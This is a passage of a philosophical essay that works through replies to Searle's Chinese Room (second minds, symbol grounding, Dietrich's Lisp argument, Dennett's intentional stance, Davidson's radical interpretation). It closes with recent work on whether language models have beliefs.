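
Harnad thought that Hayes and Perlis were both trying to dismiss Searle's inconvenient testimony that he did not understand Chinese. Hayes disqualified Searle as an improper implementation, and Perlis disqualified him for speaking at the wrong level. In the symposium by Hayes and colleagues, Harnad said that this let them go back to interpreting a system without being contradicted. He was particularly scornful of Hayes's refusal to credit Searle's body with understanding Chinese until Searle was in a coma and could no longer deny it.

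Perlis accused Harnad of circularity in turn. Computationalism, as Perlis understood it, implies that something other than Searle understands Chinese. Step 3 contradicts this, and Perlis could find no argument for that step beyond Searle's opinion. He concluded that the supposedly absurd consequence was just computationalism restated, and that people who found it absurd had disbelieved computationalism from the start. Perlis thought the man in the story was a distraction, because Searle could just as well have asserted that an ordinary computer didn't understand Chinese.

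The form of Harnad's argument is acceptable. One can reject a thesis because its consequences are incredible, as long as one has grounds for finding them incredible besides disbelief in the thesis. Searle's report gives Harnad grounds for saying that Searle would not understand Chinese, but not for saying that nothing else in Searle would. If there were a second mind in Searle's head, Searle would face the same other-minds problem about it as everyone else.

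Harnad's own views make this hard for him to resist. He told Dyer that only the person thinking a thought can observe it. If CP had thoughts, Searle would not be the one thinking them, so he could not observe them. Hauser attributes to Harnad the view that private experience is the only evidence of consciousness. On that view, Searle's private experience can't be evidence about anyone else's.

Harnad has other reasons to doubt that there is a second mind. People memorise things all the time without acquiring one. He also asked Dyer why anyone should believe that a computer simulating the planets would acquire a mind once someone reconfigured it to simulate a pen-pal. These points could persuade someone with no settled view of computationalism, and the story makes clear how much a computationalist has to accept, so Perlis goes too far when he says that the story adds nothing.

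But ordinary memorising may be a poor guide to what would happen here. Suppose the program takes a trillion steps to compose a reply. At one step a second, Searle would need about 32,000 years to answer one letter. Harnad says that slowness is no problem in principle, and he is right about the logic of the argument. But it is a problem for our intuitions, because we base our sense of what happens to people who memorise symbols on phone numbers and times tables.

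### How far the report should move an observer

The effect of Searle's report depends on what an observer expected beforehand. For example, three observers might each start out 40% confident that something in Searle would understand Chinese, but disagree about what it would be. These figures are invented and based on the assumption that Searle would know if he understood.

| Observer's view before the report | Searle himself would understand | A second mind would | Nothing would | Confidence in understanding after Searle says no |
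|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly divided | 20% | 20% | 60% | 25% |
| Expects what Perlis predicts | 0% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Finds second minds far-fetched | 35% | 5% | 60% | about 8% |

Searle's report rules out only that he himself understands. For the evenly divided observer, that leaves a second mind at 20% and no understanding at 60%, so the chance of a second mind becomes 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 25%. For the observer who finds second minds far-fetched, it becomes 0.05 ÷ 0.65, or about 8%. An observer who agreed with Perlis from the beginning has no reason to change their estimate, because Searle would say no whether or not there was a second mind in him.

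Perlis and Dyer can accept everything Searle reports about himself, so they are not ignoring the evidence. Harnad's case against them depends on how improbable a second mind was to begin with, and both he and they have only their intuitions about that.

Searle's report that he does not understand is also imaginary. Hayes told Harnad that wildly implausible imaginary scenarios are not evidence, and the same complaint applied to COUNT, whose successes Dyer had stipulated. In 2001 Harnad defended Searle's "no" as the only plausible prediction from what we know, which is reasonable as far as Searle's own understanding goes. Real people do run small programs in their heads when they do sums by rote, but a computationalist can deny that this gives them a second mind, since nobody thinks the rules for long division are enough for one. Searle's testimony about a program on which the two sides would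 disagree is still only a prediction.

Harnad claims that computationalism is false, so he has to show that a second mind is unlikely, and he can't do that with Searle's report. Perlis claims only that Searle hasn't refuted computationalism, and he doesn't have to prove that Virtual Jah-Sur exists to be right. An observer who says that a particular machine understands is making a stronger claim than Perlis does. The virtual-mind reply explains how a machine could understand Chinese even though a man running its program would not, but it gives the observer no reason to think that the machine does understand. Someone could just as easily use it to defend the claim that the payroll program has a mind.

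## Whether symbols can mean something to the machine itself

An observer who thinks the payroll program knows what a wage is could avoid the dispute about second minds by denying that people supply the meaning of a computer's symbols. If computing already involves meaning, someone who reads the symbols correctly is only reporting the meaning they already have. Dietrich (1990) took this position in *Computationalism* and called the phrase "formal symbol" an oxymoron.

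Dietrich argued partly from what it takes to explain a computer. Suppose a calculator multiplies by repeated addition and shows 28 after someone enters 4 × 7. To explain this, a theorist has to treat one state of the machine as the input, a later state as the output, and the states in between as the running totals 7, 14 and 21. A description of the voltages alone would leave out what the machine was computing. Dietrich concluded that every computational explanation gives meanings to a system's states. He accepted that this makes meaning very common and that even a thermostat has some.

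Harnad replied that we have to interpret a computer to understand what it is doing, but that explaining what our own understanding consists in is a different task. Otherwise, he said, every algebraist would be a cognitive scientist. He is right, because a system need not have the knowledge we use to explain it. A dog can limp without knowing the names of the bones that a vet would use to explain the limp.

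### Looking up x

Dietrich's other argument does not depend on what a theorist needs. It concerns what happens when a computer runs something like these two lines of Lisp:

```
(setq x 6)
(+ x 1)
```

The first line stores `6` under the name `x`. The second adds 1 to whatever `x` stands for, and the Lisp system prints 7. If someone changes the `6` to a `9`, the second line gives 10, although nobody has altered it. Dietrich's argument about the second line runs as follows:

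1. To manipulate a symbol purely formally is to manipulate it without regard to what it denotes, and without relying on its denoting anything.
2. The Lisp system cannot add 1 to a letter, so it has to find the value of `x`.
3. That value is another Lisp expression, `6`. The system therefore treats `x` as denoting `6`, whatever people take `x` to mean.
4. What the system does next depends on `x` having a meaning for the system, and on which meaning it has.
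5. So the computer is not merely a formal symbol manipulator.

A gardener might use `x` for the number of lettuces in a bed. According to Dietrich, `x` means only the expression `6` to the machine, and the machine is not conscious of this meaning. He did not claim that the computer knows about lettuces, or even about the number six.

Harnad rewrote Dietrich's statement of this argument with "SSSS" in place of the Lisp expressions. In Harnad's version, the system needs a value for SSSS′ before it can evaluate SSSS, and the value it finds is SSSS″. Harnad concluded that the system only looks up one meaningless symbol and gets another, and that "look-up does not capture meaning".

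Harnad's rewriting achieves less than he wanted because it keeps the words that matter in Dietrich's argument, which are "variable", "denoting" and "meaning". The argument never relied on what `x` or `6` means to a reader. The rewriting also keeps the link from one symbol to the other. An engineer can confirm this link by storing something else under SSSS′ and watching the output change, so it is a fact about the machine and not a product of the engineer's interpretation.

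The link from `x` to `6` may still be too weak to count as reference, because it works like a cross-reference in a library's card catalogue. The card for Samuel Clemens might say only "see Twain, Mark". A clerk who can't read could find the second card by matching the shapes of the letters, but could follow such links all day without learning that either name belonged to a man from Missouri.

Ordinary reference also allows for mistakes. A gardener who sees a dead leaf at dusk and thinks "slug" is wrong. The reference of `x` to `6` cannot be mistaken in this way, because whatever the machine has stored under `x` is its value. If there are really seven lettuces in the bed, the person who typed 6 made the mistake.

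Dietrich was stricter about look-up elsewhere in the same article. He imagined a device that answers 4 × 7 by finding 28 in a stored table, and denied that it multiplies, because somebody had to work out the products before building it. By that standard, Dyer's COUNT is not multiplying when it recalls that 7 × 9 is 63. Programs often do work out the values of their own variables, as Dietrich could reply, but a program that counts lettuces by adding up figures someone has typed in still depends on that person for any connection with lettuces.

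### What Dietrich and Harnad agreed about

Harnad wanted a system's symbols to mean something to the system itself. Dietrich doubted that this requirement makes sense even for people. He said he understood the words he was writing, but those were public marks on a page, not the symbols in his head. He also saw an infinite regress, because if understanding a symbol takes further symbols, the system must understand those too.

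Someone might answer that we need to understand only the few symbols we are attending to. Dietrich found this plausible, but he pointed out that computers can also produce symbols about symbols. He thought that if people have something more, it must be consciousness or a sense of self, and philosophers should say so. He did not credit computers with either, and he suspected that being a computer would be like being "an intelligent rock".

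Harnad said he couldn't see what it would mean not to understand one's own symbols, except when doing mathematics by rote. He thought Dietrich had confused this with the fact that much of what happens in our heads is unconscious. But he agreed that consciousness was what mattered, and in 1993 he said he recognised only the kind of meaning in the heads of conscious beings. The two men therefore agreed that `x` leads the machine to `6` and that the machine is not conscious of it, but they disagreed about whether to call this meaning.

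In 1993 Dietrich accused Harnad of begging the question by defining computation in terms of shapes, which builds in the feature that Harnad then uses to reject computationalism. Dietrich added that he had no idea what rules operating only on shapes would be in a real computer. In a response printed with Dietrich's commentary, Harnad said that as far as he knew, his definition was equivalent to Dietrich's definition in terms of computable functions.

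Harnad's definition, under which the rules depend only on the shapes of the symbols, is acceptable, but it does not imply that the symbols are meaningless. A printing press also responds only to the shapes of the letters, and the author of the book still meant something by them. Harnad goes beyond his definition when he concludes that the symbols are meaningless, and Dietrich's complaint about that step is fair. Harnad then asked Dietrich to show that a computer consciously means what people read into it, which is more than Dietrich had claimed.

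### Chairs, slugs and hotel rooms

Harnad compared a symbol system to a Chinese dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Someone who knows no Chinese can look up a character, then the characters in its definition, and go on forever without learning what any of them stands for. Looking up `x` takes the machine from one expression to only one other. Dyer, answering Harnad, thought that a much richer internal structure would give a program real knowledge of the world.

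Dyer replied that in language-processing programs, words lead to internal representations as well as to other words, and these representations relate to one another roughly as the corresponding things do. A chair has four legs, so its representation has parts for them. Some chairs are wooden and wood can splinter, so the program also needs representations of materials, pointed shapes, and skin that a point can pierce. To picture a chair as people do, the program needs to represent positions and movements in space.

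Dyer thought that if the Chinese word for "chair" led to a structure like this, and the program used the structure exactly as his own brain did, the program would know as much about chairs as he did. He saw no reason why it would need contact with real chairs. It only had to behave as if it remembered seeing one.

The difficulty is that a match in structure doesn't determine which things the symbols are about. Suppose a program holds four records, written here with single letters so that the names give nothing away:

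| Record | Read as furniture | Read as gardening |
|---|---|---|
| `P(a, b)` | Chairs have legs | Gardens have lettuces |
| `Q(b, c)` | Legs contain wood | Lettuces feed slugs |
| `R(c, d)` | Wood sheds splinters | Slugs leave trails |
| `S(d, e)` | Splinters pierce skin | Trails cross paths |

Dyer would say that a real program has thousands of records, and that the gardening reading would not fit many more of them. For example, it would not fit a record that chairs have four legs, because few gardens have exactly four lettuces. Codebreakers rule out wrong keys in the same way.

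But an observer can build a rival reading that no further record can rule out. The observer starts with the furniture reading and swaps two of its objects, so that the symbol for chairs now stands for slugs and vice versa, then adjusts the relations to compensate. The symbol that meant "has legs" now means "has legs or is a slug, but is not a chair". The record saying that chairs have legs now says that slugs have legs or are slugs, but are not chairs, which is true. If the observer adjusts every relation in the same way, each true record stays true, however many the program has.

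If we reject the swapped reading because nobody would choose it, we let people's preferences determine what the symbols mean. Dyer wanted the program's own structure to determine that. He could answer that having legs is a real feature of the world in a way that the contrived relation is not, and that symbols stand for real features where they can.

Even so, structure does not always settle what a representation refers to. If two hotel rooms have identical furniture in identical positions, a record of the bed, the desk, the chair and the distances between them fits both rooms equally well, with no contrived relations. Yet a guest who stayed in room 12 and remembers a wobbly chair is remembering the chair in room 12, even if the one next door wobbles just as much. She remembers that chair because she sat on it, and the structure of her memory cannot explain this, since it matches both chairs.

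In his reply to Dyer, Harnad objected that a correspondence between symbols and objects can still depend on an interpreter's mind, and he asked for a causal connection instead. Dyer came close to assuming one himself when he said that an organism whose representations resemble the world has a better chance of surviving. That is plausible for an animal that has to avoid real splinters, but such an animal has eyes and skin that connect its representations to the objects around it. Without that connection, an accurate representation won't help the animal if it matches some other place.

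Structure still matters, because a bell that rings whenever someone pushes a chair against it has a causal connection with chairs but knows nothing about them. Dyer described much of what a person has beyond such a connection, including the knowledge that chairs break and that people sit on them.

### Getting used to symbols

Dyer wanted internal structure to take the place of contact with the world. Rapaport argues in *Semiotic Systems, Computers, and the Mind* that nobody has direct contact with the world. He calls his theory "syntactic semantics". Semantics usually concerns relations between two sets, such as words and things, whereas syntax concerns relations within one set. Rapaport tries to show that all the relations between words and things that a mind can use lie within one set.

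Rapaport's example is a pink ice cube. Light from the cube reaches his eye, and about a tenth of a second later his brain produces an experience of something pink and cubic. He connects a representation of the words "ice cube" in his head with a representation of the cube, also in his head, rather than with the cube itself. Both representations belong to a single internal language, so the connection between them counts as syntax. Rapaport argues that a computer with a camera could build the same two representations and connect them in the same way, so if people do semantics this way, computers can too.

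Rapaport then has to explain how any of the internal symbols come to make sense. We often understand one thing through another, such as a French word through an English one. But we must already understand the English word, perhaps through something else. This resembles the regress that Dietrich used to cast doubt on the idea of understanding one's own symbols. Rapaport ends the regress with a set of symbols that a system understands in terms of the set itself. The system gets used to the symbols, and this basic kind of understanding consists only in relations among them.

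Chess makes the proposal attractive. A chess bishop is nothing more than its role in the game, so someone who knows how it moves, and how that affects the other pieces, knows what it is without having met a real bishop. The same may be true of numbers, but there is a good deal more to being a slug than the position of "slug" among other words. This is one reason Dyer's COUNT is more persuasive than a program that talks about slugs.

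The Chinese dictionary is a problem for Rapaport here. He mentions ordinary English dictionaries as a case where the relations between words and meanings stay within one set of expressions, but an English speaker can learn from such a dictionary because she already knows most of the words in it. Someone with only the Chinese dictionary could also get used to it, and after enough years he might recite definitions and notice when a character was out of place. This is roughly what Searle imagined doing in his room, and anyone who thinks Searle would understand nothing will say the same of the man with the dictionary. Rapaport can call this familiarity understanding, but he needs a further argument to persuade them.

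Rapaport was replying to the philosopher James Fetzer, who held that marks affect a computer through their shapes, sizes and positions but do not stand for anything to the computer. Rapaport pointed out that Fetzer had to show that marks could not stand for anything to a machine, because even if they do not in present machines, they might in later ones. This is a good reply to someone who says that machines will never think, but it does not show that getting used to marks would be enough for them to stand for something to a machine.

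The ice cube does not show that meaning is internal either. If an aunt's letter takes two days to reach her nephew, he has only the letter in front of him, but he still learns about her garden rather than about the letter. Similarly, a delay between the cube and the experience doesn't mean that the experience is about something in the head. Rapaport acknowledges that causal links run from the cube to the representations in both the person and the computer. Those links explain why the representations are about this cube and not an identical one in the next tray.

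He was also willing to limit his argument to computers with sensors and the means to act on the world, although he thought a deluded machine in an imaginary world would be in the same position. The limited version does not cover the gardening program, which only exchanges letters. An observer who wanted to use Rapaport's theory to show that the program understands "slug" would have to defend the broader version.

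### Whether meaning does any work

Hayes, who thought that the meanings of a computer's symbols influence what it does, approached the problem from engineering. In the symposium by Hayes and colleagues, he recalled an old machine that seemed to play chess until people discovered a man hidden inside it. The man's knowledge of chess explained the machine's play, but Hayes's Macintosh did what he told it to with nobody inside. For centuries, he said, the best explanation of how a symbol's meaning could affect a physical body had been that a soul was attached to it. Computers made possible a different explanation that needed only circuits, which understand nothing and open and close gates according to ordinary physics.

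Harnad denied that meaning has this influence. He told Dietrich that the manipulations depend only on rules about shapes. His being able to interpret what a machine is doing does not show that the machine uses his interpretation.

The payroll program illustrates what each of them had in mind. Suppose the code 7 on a timesheet stands for an hour of overtime. If a clerk types "seven" instead, the program reports an error, even though the meaning is the same. If the managers decide that 7 will now stand for an hour of unpaid leave, the program still adds money. The symbol's shape therefore determines what the program does. The pay was right before the change because the programmers had chosen rules that suited what the code meant, so the meaning influenced the program through them.

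When someone replaces `6` with `9` in Dietrich's example, the machine responds to the change from one stored shape to another, even though the shape of `x` stays the same. Rapaport quotes a textbook which says that people can give a pattern of bits any meaning if they do so consistently. The pattern 01000001, for example, can be the number 65 or the letter A. A programmer declares which it is, and the machine prints "65" or "A" accordingly. The declaration acts as an interpretation inside the machine, but it works because it is also a pattern of bits, so the machine is again responding to stored shapes.

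Harnad cannot conclude that symbols mean nothing to a computer just because it does not respond separately to what they are about. Neurones do not respond separately to what their signals are about either. Harnad's better point is that the shapes of a computer's symbols are arbitrary in relation to what people take them to mean. But the sound of the word "slug" is arbitrary too, so the question is what else connects a symbol with its object.

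An experiment could separate Hayes's claim from Harnad's. The experimenter would change what a symbol stands for, but not its shape or the program, and see whether the machine began to use the symbol differently. The payroll program would fail this test. A human clerk who didn't know about the new code might also get the first month's pay wrong. But she could notice that the people with the most sevens had empty desks, and start deducting money instead of adding it.

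Suppose a program did the same. It compared the timesheets with records from a sensor on the office door and began to treat 7 as leave without anyone rewriting its rules. Its behaviour would then have followed a change in what the symbol stood for, as Hayes claimed. Harnad could say that every step still only manipulated shapes, but he could no longer say that the link between 7 and absence existed only in somebody's reading of the program, because part of that link would run from the employees to the program through the door sensor.

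This experiment would not meet Harnad's demand that Dietrich show whether a system consciously means what people take it to mean. In his response to Dietrich's commentary, Harnad said that nobody could ever establish this, even for a robot that behaved exactly like a person. By his standard, a program that learned about unpaid leave might still mean nothing by 7, whereas by Dietrich's, two lines of Lisp were already enough to show that symbols can mean something to the machine.

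## The reply that all understanding is attributed by interpretation

Nobody could show that a machine met Harnad's standard, and some philosophers, known as interpretationists, think that people don't meet it either. They hold that there is no fact about what a person believes or means beyond the best interpretation of her behaviour. If they are right, an observer who interprets a computer is only doing what we all do with one another, and Harnad cannot object that the meanings come from an interpreter.

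### The intentional stance

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, an engineer predicts what an alarm clock will do from its materials and the laws of physics. From the design stance, its owner ignores the materials and expects it to ring at the time she set because it was designed to. From the intentional stance, an observer treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs and desires. Dennett claims that any system is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word" if an observer can reliably predict a wide variety of its behaviour from the intentional stance.

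This seems to allow us to attribute beliefs to anything. Dennett's example is the lectern in his lecture room, which could be said to stay where it is because it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there. He excludes the lectern because we already knew it would do nothing and chose its beliefs to match, so the stance predicts nothing we couldn't have predicted without it.

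His example of a useful prediction is based on a telephone call. A woman repeats that the caller is bringing the boss home to dinner within the hour, and asks for a bottle of wine. Anyone who overhears her can predict that a car will soon stop outside and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. A Martian who knew only physics could make the same prediction, but he would have to calculate many other events, such as the car braking at a junction five miles away and so avoiding a collision.

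The philosopher Robert Nozick objected that such Martians would have no need to treat us as believers, so our beliefs seem to exist only for observers who cannot predict our behavior from physics alone. Dennett replies that the Martians would miss something real. A stockbroker who wants 500 shares in General Motors could order them with any of countless finger movements and sounds, with the same effect on the market. Someone who predicted only the movements would not see what they had in common. Dennett holds that we can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but that whether it works is an objective matter.

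### Dots, bets and a very large chess player

Dennett (1991) says in *Real Patterns* that a pattern exists in data if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anybody ever thinks of that description. His example is a picture of ten rows of ninety dots, printed as black and white bars ten dots wide, with some dots changed at random. Sending the picture one dot at a time takes 900 bits. Sending "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for dots 57, 88 ..." often takes fewer.

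The saving depends on the number of exceptions. If a proportion *p* of the dots have changed colour, the average cost of recording which ones is given by a formula of Shannon's:

900 × [−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)]

| Dots that have changed colour | Bits needed to record them | Saving on 900 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73 | 827 |
| 10% | 422 | 478 |
| 25% | 730 | 170 |
| 50% | 900 | none |

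Describing the bars themselves takes a few more bits. At 50% the picture is pure noise, and someone who says it "really" shows bars has to list so many exceptions that describing it as bars saves no bits.

Dennett adds that if someone rewrote one of the noisier pictures in hexadecimal, people could hardly tell it from random digits, although the pattern would still be there. Likewise, if a machine's symbols showed a pattern of belief, encrypting them as Harnad proposed would hide the pattern without removing it.

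Dennett uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells invented by the mathematician John Conway, to extend his argument from dots to beliefs. If exactly three of a cell's eight neighbours are on, the cell is on at the next tick. If exactly two are on, it stays as it was. Otherwise it is off. Mathematicians have proved that a pattern of these cells could work as a general-purpose computer, so a pattern of roughly ten trillion cells could play chess against itself. An observer could predict White's next move by applying the rule to every cell for hundreds of thousands of ticks, or by working out the best move for White.

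The second method sometimes fails, because the program may play badly, but someone who used it to bet on the next move would make money. Dennett contrasts this with astrology, where people have got rich by selling the patterns to others but never by betting on them. Harnad likened mental interpretations of computers to astrology, but Dennett's argument is stronger on this point, because an interpretation that wins bets is unlike a horoscope.

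It doesn't follow that winning bets is all there is to having a mind. In his reply to Dietrich, Harnad warned against saying that a thermostat turns on the furnace because it feels cold, or that a chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". He could agree that the second description lets us predict the program's moves and still ask whether the program thinks anything. Dennett's examples show that a pattern can be real even if only an interpreter would notice it. They don't show that beliefs are patterns of this kind, and a computer that plays good chess cannot show it either.

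### The coin detector that went to Panama

Searle distinguished the intrinsic meaning of thoughts from the derived meaning of words in a book. Harnad preferred to recast this distinction as the question of whether it is "correct" to interpret a thing as having a mind. Dennett also thinks interpretations can be correct, but for him the correct one is whichever predicts best.

Dennett attacked Searle's distinction with the example of a "two-bitser", a coin detector in an American drinks machine. The detector enters a state, Q, when someone inserts a US quarter. If a metal disc of the same size and weight also puts it into Q, we say that it has made a mistake. Suppose the detector goes to Panama. American mints struck the quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as quarters, and standard drinks machines cannot tell the two coins apart. If a Panamanian drinks company chooses the detector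 because it accepts quarter-balboas, Q now means that a quarter-balboa has arrived, and an American quarter causes an error, even though nothing inside the detector has changed. If the detector had reached Panama by accident, its first acceptance of a coin there would have meant nothing.

Searle could accept all this, since a drinks machine has only derived meaning. But Dennett thinks people are in the same position. He imagines someone who sleeps in a capsule inside a robot in order to see the twenty-fifth century. For four hundred years the robot has to find energy, avoid danger and make deals with other robots, and it may form plans its owner never foresaw. On Searle's distinction, the robot's meaning is only derived from the sleeper, however clever the robot gets. But natural selection in effect built us to preserve our genes, so by the same reasoning our meaning is derived too. Dennett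 concludes that when two interpretations of a person fit equally well, no deeper fact settles which is right.

Nanay (2006) calls this strategy surprising, because people who think that computers can think usually argue that a computer's meanings are not derived. *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) responds that Dennett fails to show that our thoughts lack meaning of their own. It finds four separate claims in his argument, among them that people have only derived meaning and that there is no distinction between original and derived meaning. These two claims are hard to reconcile, because the first uses the distinction that the second rejects.

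Unlike the sleeper, who has purposes to lend the robot, genes have no thoughts for us to borrow. Dennett noticed this problem and asked how literal meaning could depend on something that has meaning only metaphorically. The natural answer is that meaning can arise from processes that have none. That does not make our meanings derived in Searle's sense, but it undermines a common argument against machines. If blind selection could produce creatures that mean things, we cannot rule out a machine just because engineers built it, though whether any particular machine means something is still open.

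### Interpreting strangers and old letters

The philosopher Donald Davidson came to interpretationism through language. Suppose a visitor who doesn't know the local language hears a woman say the same sentence whenever it rains. If she believes it is raining, the sentence may well mean "it's raining". If she believes her late grandmother is watering the garden, it may mean something else. The visitor needs to know her beliefs to work out what she means, but he has to understand what she says to find out most of her beliefs.

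Davidson called this task radical interpretation. He thought the visitor had to assign beliefs and meanings together. Under a principle of charity, the visitor assumes that, by his own standards, the woman is mostly consistent and mostly right about what is in front of her, and he chooses the meanings that make her so. If Davidson is right, we interpret people in a circle too.

The German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer argued in *Truth and Method* (1960) that a circle of this kind is not vicious. Readers always approach a text with some expectation of what it will say, but they can discover that the expectation is wrong when the text fails to make sense. This happened to the reader who thought the old letter was about savings and then came to the drowned cows. The visitor can also discover that he is wrong. If the woman says her sentence under a clear sky while shaking hands with a neighbour,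 he has to reconsider what it means.

An interpreter can make excuses for behavior that doesn't fit an interpretation. Dennett gives the example of someone who insists that a woman didn't believe her gun was loaded, because she thought the bullets were chocolates wrapped in foil. Enough stories like this would save any interpretation, but each makes the description longer, and eventually it would be shorter to list what the woman did.

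Even without excuses, two interpretations may both fit the evidence. Davidson thought this harmless, comparing it to giving the same air temperature as 32 degrees Fahrenheit or 0 degrees Celsius. Dennett thinks the disagreement can be more substantial. He imagines two observers, Brown and Jones, who attribute somewhat different beliefs to a woman called Ella. Each predicts her behavior well over the years and counts his failures as noise, but they may make opposite predictions about whether she will kill herself. If Brown is right on that occasion, it need not show that his account of her was better overall.

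From Gadamer's answer, an observer of the gardening program can conclude only that the letters are not noise, which code-breaking had already shown. Gadamer's reader assumes that someone wrote the old letter to say something, and the visitor assumes that the woman is talking. A reader can correct her view of what an author meant many times without testing whether there was an author.

### The case that nobody has to interpret

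Harnad's answer to all these philosophers is that each of us knows our own mind from the inside. A person does not have to predict their own behaviour to find out that they are thinking. If so, at least one mind exists regardless of how anyone interprets it, and having a mind cannot consist only in being interpreted as having one.

The answer shows less than it seems to, because knowing that I am thinking is different from knowing what my thought is about. Dennett imagines taking a man called Jones to a planet where the animals that look like horses are a different species. When Jones looks out of the window and thinks "horse", he can be certain that he is having a thought. It is harder to say whether he is mistaking a local animal for a horse or correctly thinking of the local species, and looking inward won't help him. Interpretationism might therefore be right about what thoughts mean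 even if it is wrong about whether anyone is thinking them.

Harnad closes this gap by tying thinking to feeling. He sees no reason to believe that the two can be separated, and suggests that the ability to think may be grounded in the ability to feel. But a computationalist who defines understanding as a competence can reply that Harnad has changed the subject. If a machine explains a lease, finds a clause that would ruin the tenant and suggests a better one, people who ask whether it understood the lease are usually not asking whether it felt anything.

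The second problem concerns other people. Harnad allows that even a being identical to him down to the neurones and molecules might have no mind, but says we shouldn't worry about this possibility for long, and most of us don't. But if nobody can observe another's feelings, a critic will say that we interpret our friends just as we interpret machines, and that Harnad isn't justified in being more confident that our friends have minds.

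This reply overstates the problem. Our evidence about friends goes beyond their behaviour, because they have the same kind of brain as we do and grew up in much the same way. Our own case is a small sample, but it supports a conclusion about a friend better than one about a computer. On Harnad's position, it is therefore uncertain whether other people understand, but less uncertain than whether machines do, although the position gives us no way to measure the difference.

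### Readings that could have failed

The lectern, the bets and the old letter suggest a criterion that both sides could use. An interpretation counts as evidence to the extent that it could have failed. An observer can apply this criterion by comparing how likely the system's behaviour was under that interpretation with how likely it was under the best description that mentions no beliefs.

A thermostat can be interpreted as believing that the room is too cold. This interpretation could prove wrong, because the boiler might stay off on a freezing night. But "the switch closes below 18 degrees" gives the same predictions, so watching the thermostat for a year would give no reason to prefer the interpretation that attributes a belief. The mechanism also has no particular connection with heat. Dennett points out that, with different attachments, it could control the water in a tank or the speed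 of a train. He would credit it at most with believing that some A is too F, with A and F left unspecified.

*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a "unity condition" to exclude such cases. Under this condition, we should speak of beliefs only where they bring together episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. A thermostat fails the condition because its episodes already have something obvious in common, which is that a switch closes at a given temperature.

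A chess program does better. Dennett says that perhaps half a dozen of the legal moves in a typical position have anything to be said for them. Suppose there are thirty legal moves each time and the program chooses one of the six sensible ones ten times running. A machine that moved at random would do this with probability

(6 ÷ 30)¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000001

or about once in ten million attempts. The observer can be confident that the program's moves serve the goal of winning. However, someone with enough patience could follow the program's own instructions and predict every move exactly. Dennett would say that this doesn't make the pattern any less real, as with the Martians. But a program with "nobody home", to use Harnad's phrase, would choose the same good moves, so the ten moves do not count against him.

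Interpreting a person produces far more predictions that could turn out wrong than interpreting a thermostat does. Someone who knows the woman on the telephone can predict what she will do at a funeral, in a traffic jam or on finding a stranger's purse. No simple rule yields the same predictions, as one does for the thermostat. Yet a being that behaved exactly like her and felt nothing would pass all these tests. Applied to behaviour, the criterion can distinguish a person from a thermostat, but it cannot show that a person feels, and for that we rely on the person's likeness to ourselves.

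So the criterion can support claims about what a system can do, what it aims at and how well its actions fit together. Anyone who thinks understanding consists of these things can use the criterion to test for understanding. Harnad cannot dismiss the results as circular, but he can say that he is asking a different question.

### Interpretationism about language models

Philosophers now ask these questions about language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether these programs have beliefs, desires and intentions. They require both internal representations and dispositions to act, and argue that language models meet key conditions from each of the main theories of representation. Their test is stricter than Dennett's, which requires only that the intentional stance predict the system's behaviour.

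Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested the behavioural half experimentally. They started from a definition by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if its actions can be predicted well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. They gave several models the records of 500 patients and asked sixteen questions about each patient's risk of kidney disease, some about how likely the disease was and others about decisions, such as whether to order a test. They did the same with 500 positions from Werewolf, a game in which players try to find the secret werewolf among them, and with 500 predictions about social-science experiments.

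Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a single hidden number *z*, between 0 and 1, lay behind all sixteen answers to a case. They called it the model's degree of belief. For each yes-or-no decision, they supposed that

logit Pr(yes) = *α* + *β* × logit(*z*), with *β* greater than 0

where logit(*p*) is the logarithm of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). In words, a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. The restriction is important because, as Smolin and Wilder note, one number could encode any behaviour at all if the rules linking it to the answers were flexible enough. Putnam used that kind of freedom to make a rock run every program. By fixing the form of the link in advance, Smolin and Wilder gave their interpretation a chance to fail.

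Smolin and Wilder estimated *z* from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate. Smolin and Wilder also posed the same decision in different words, telling a model that it should act if the probability was above one third, that missing a case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or that a bet would win two points or lose one. A rational agent who cared only about average results would treat all three alike. The strongest models nearly did, but weaker ones often accepted the bet only at a higher probability.

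These results count against the claim that a strong model's answers are a jumble with no underlying order, but they are weaker evidence of belief in any richer sense. A kidney-risk calculator with some random noise added would also give sixteen answers that one number could predict, and few people would say that it believed the patient was ill. But the calculator could not play Werewolf, and the strongest models remained predictable when Smolin and Wilder tested them on a subject they had not used to fit the link. The range of the models' abilities makes simple rival explanations less plausible, as it does with a person. Smolin and Wilder say that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models have beliefs.

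They also found it unclear who the believer would be. They had two models reason about the same patient's case several times, then asked the models repeatedly for a probability after each line of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers depended on which line of reasoning preceded them. Copies of one model can therefore reach different "beliefs" about the same patient. An interpretationist can attribute the belief to the conversation instead of the model, but people who ask what ChatGPT thinks usually assume there is one answer.

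*AI and World Models* (2026) rejects this approach, describing the intentional stance as an instinct that misleads people into crediting language models with minds, and asserts that the models contain no beliefs. People do have this instinct, but Dennett's claim was about how well the stance predicts behavior, and that claim could be true even if the instinct is unreliable. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* discusses a more demanding standard for calling internal states beliefs. They should be mostly true, fit together, occur across many subjects and guide what the system produces, and a model could fail to meet any of these conditions.

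Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a model's words have literal meaning only if the model has intentions of the right kind, which they think it cannot plausibly have. An interpretationist will reply that a model has intentions if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough. The model's fluent output cannot settle this, because the two sides disagree about what the output is evidence of.

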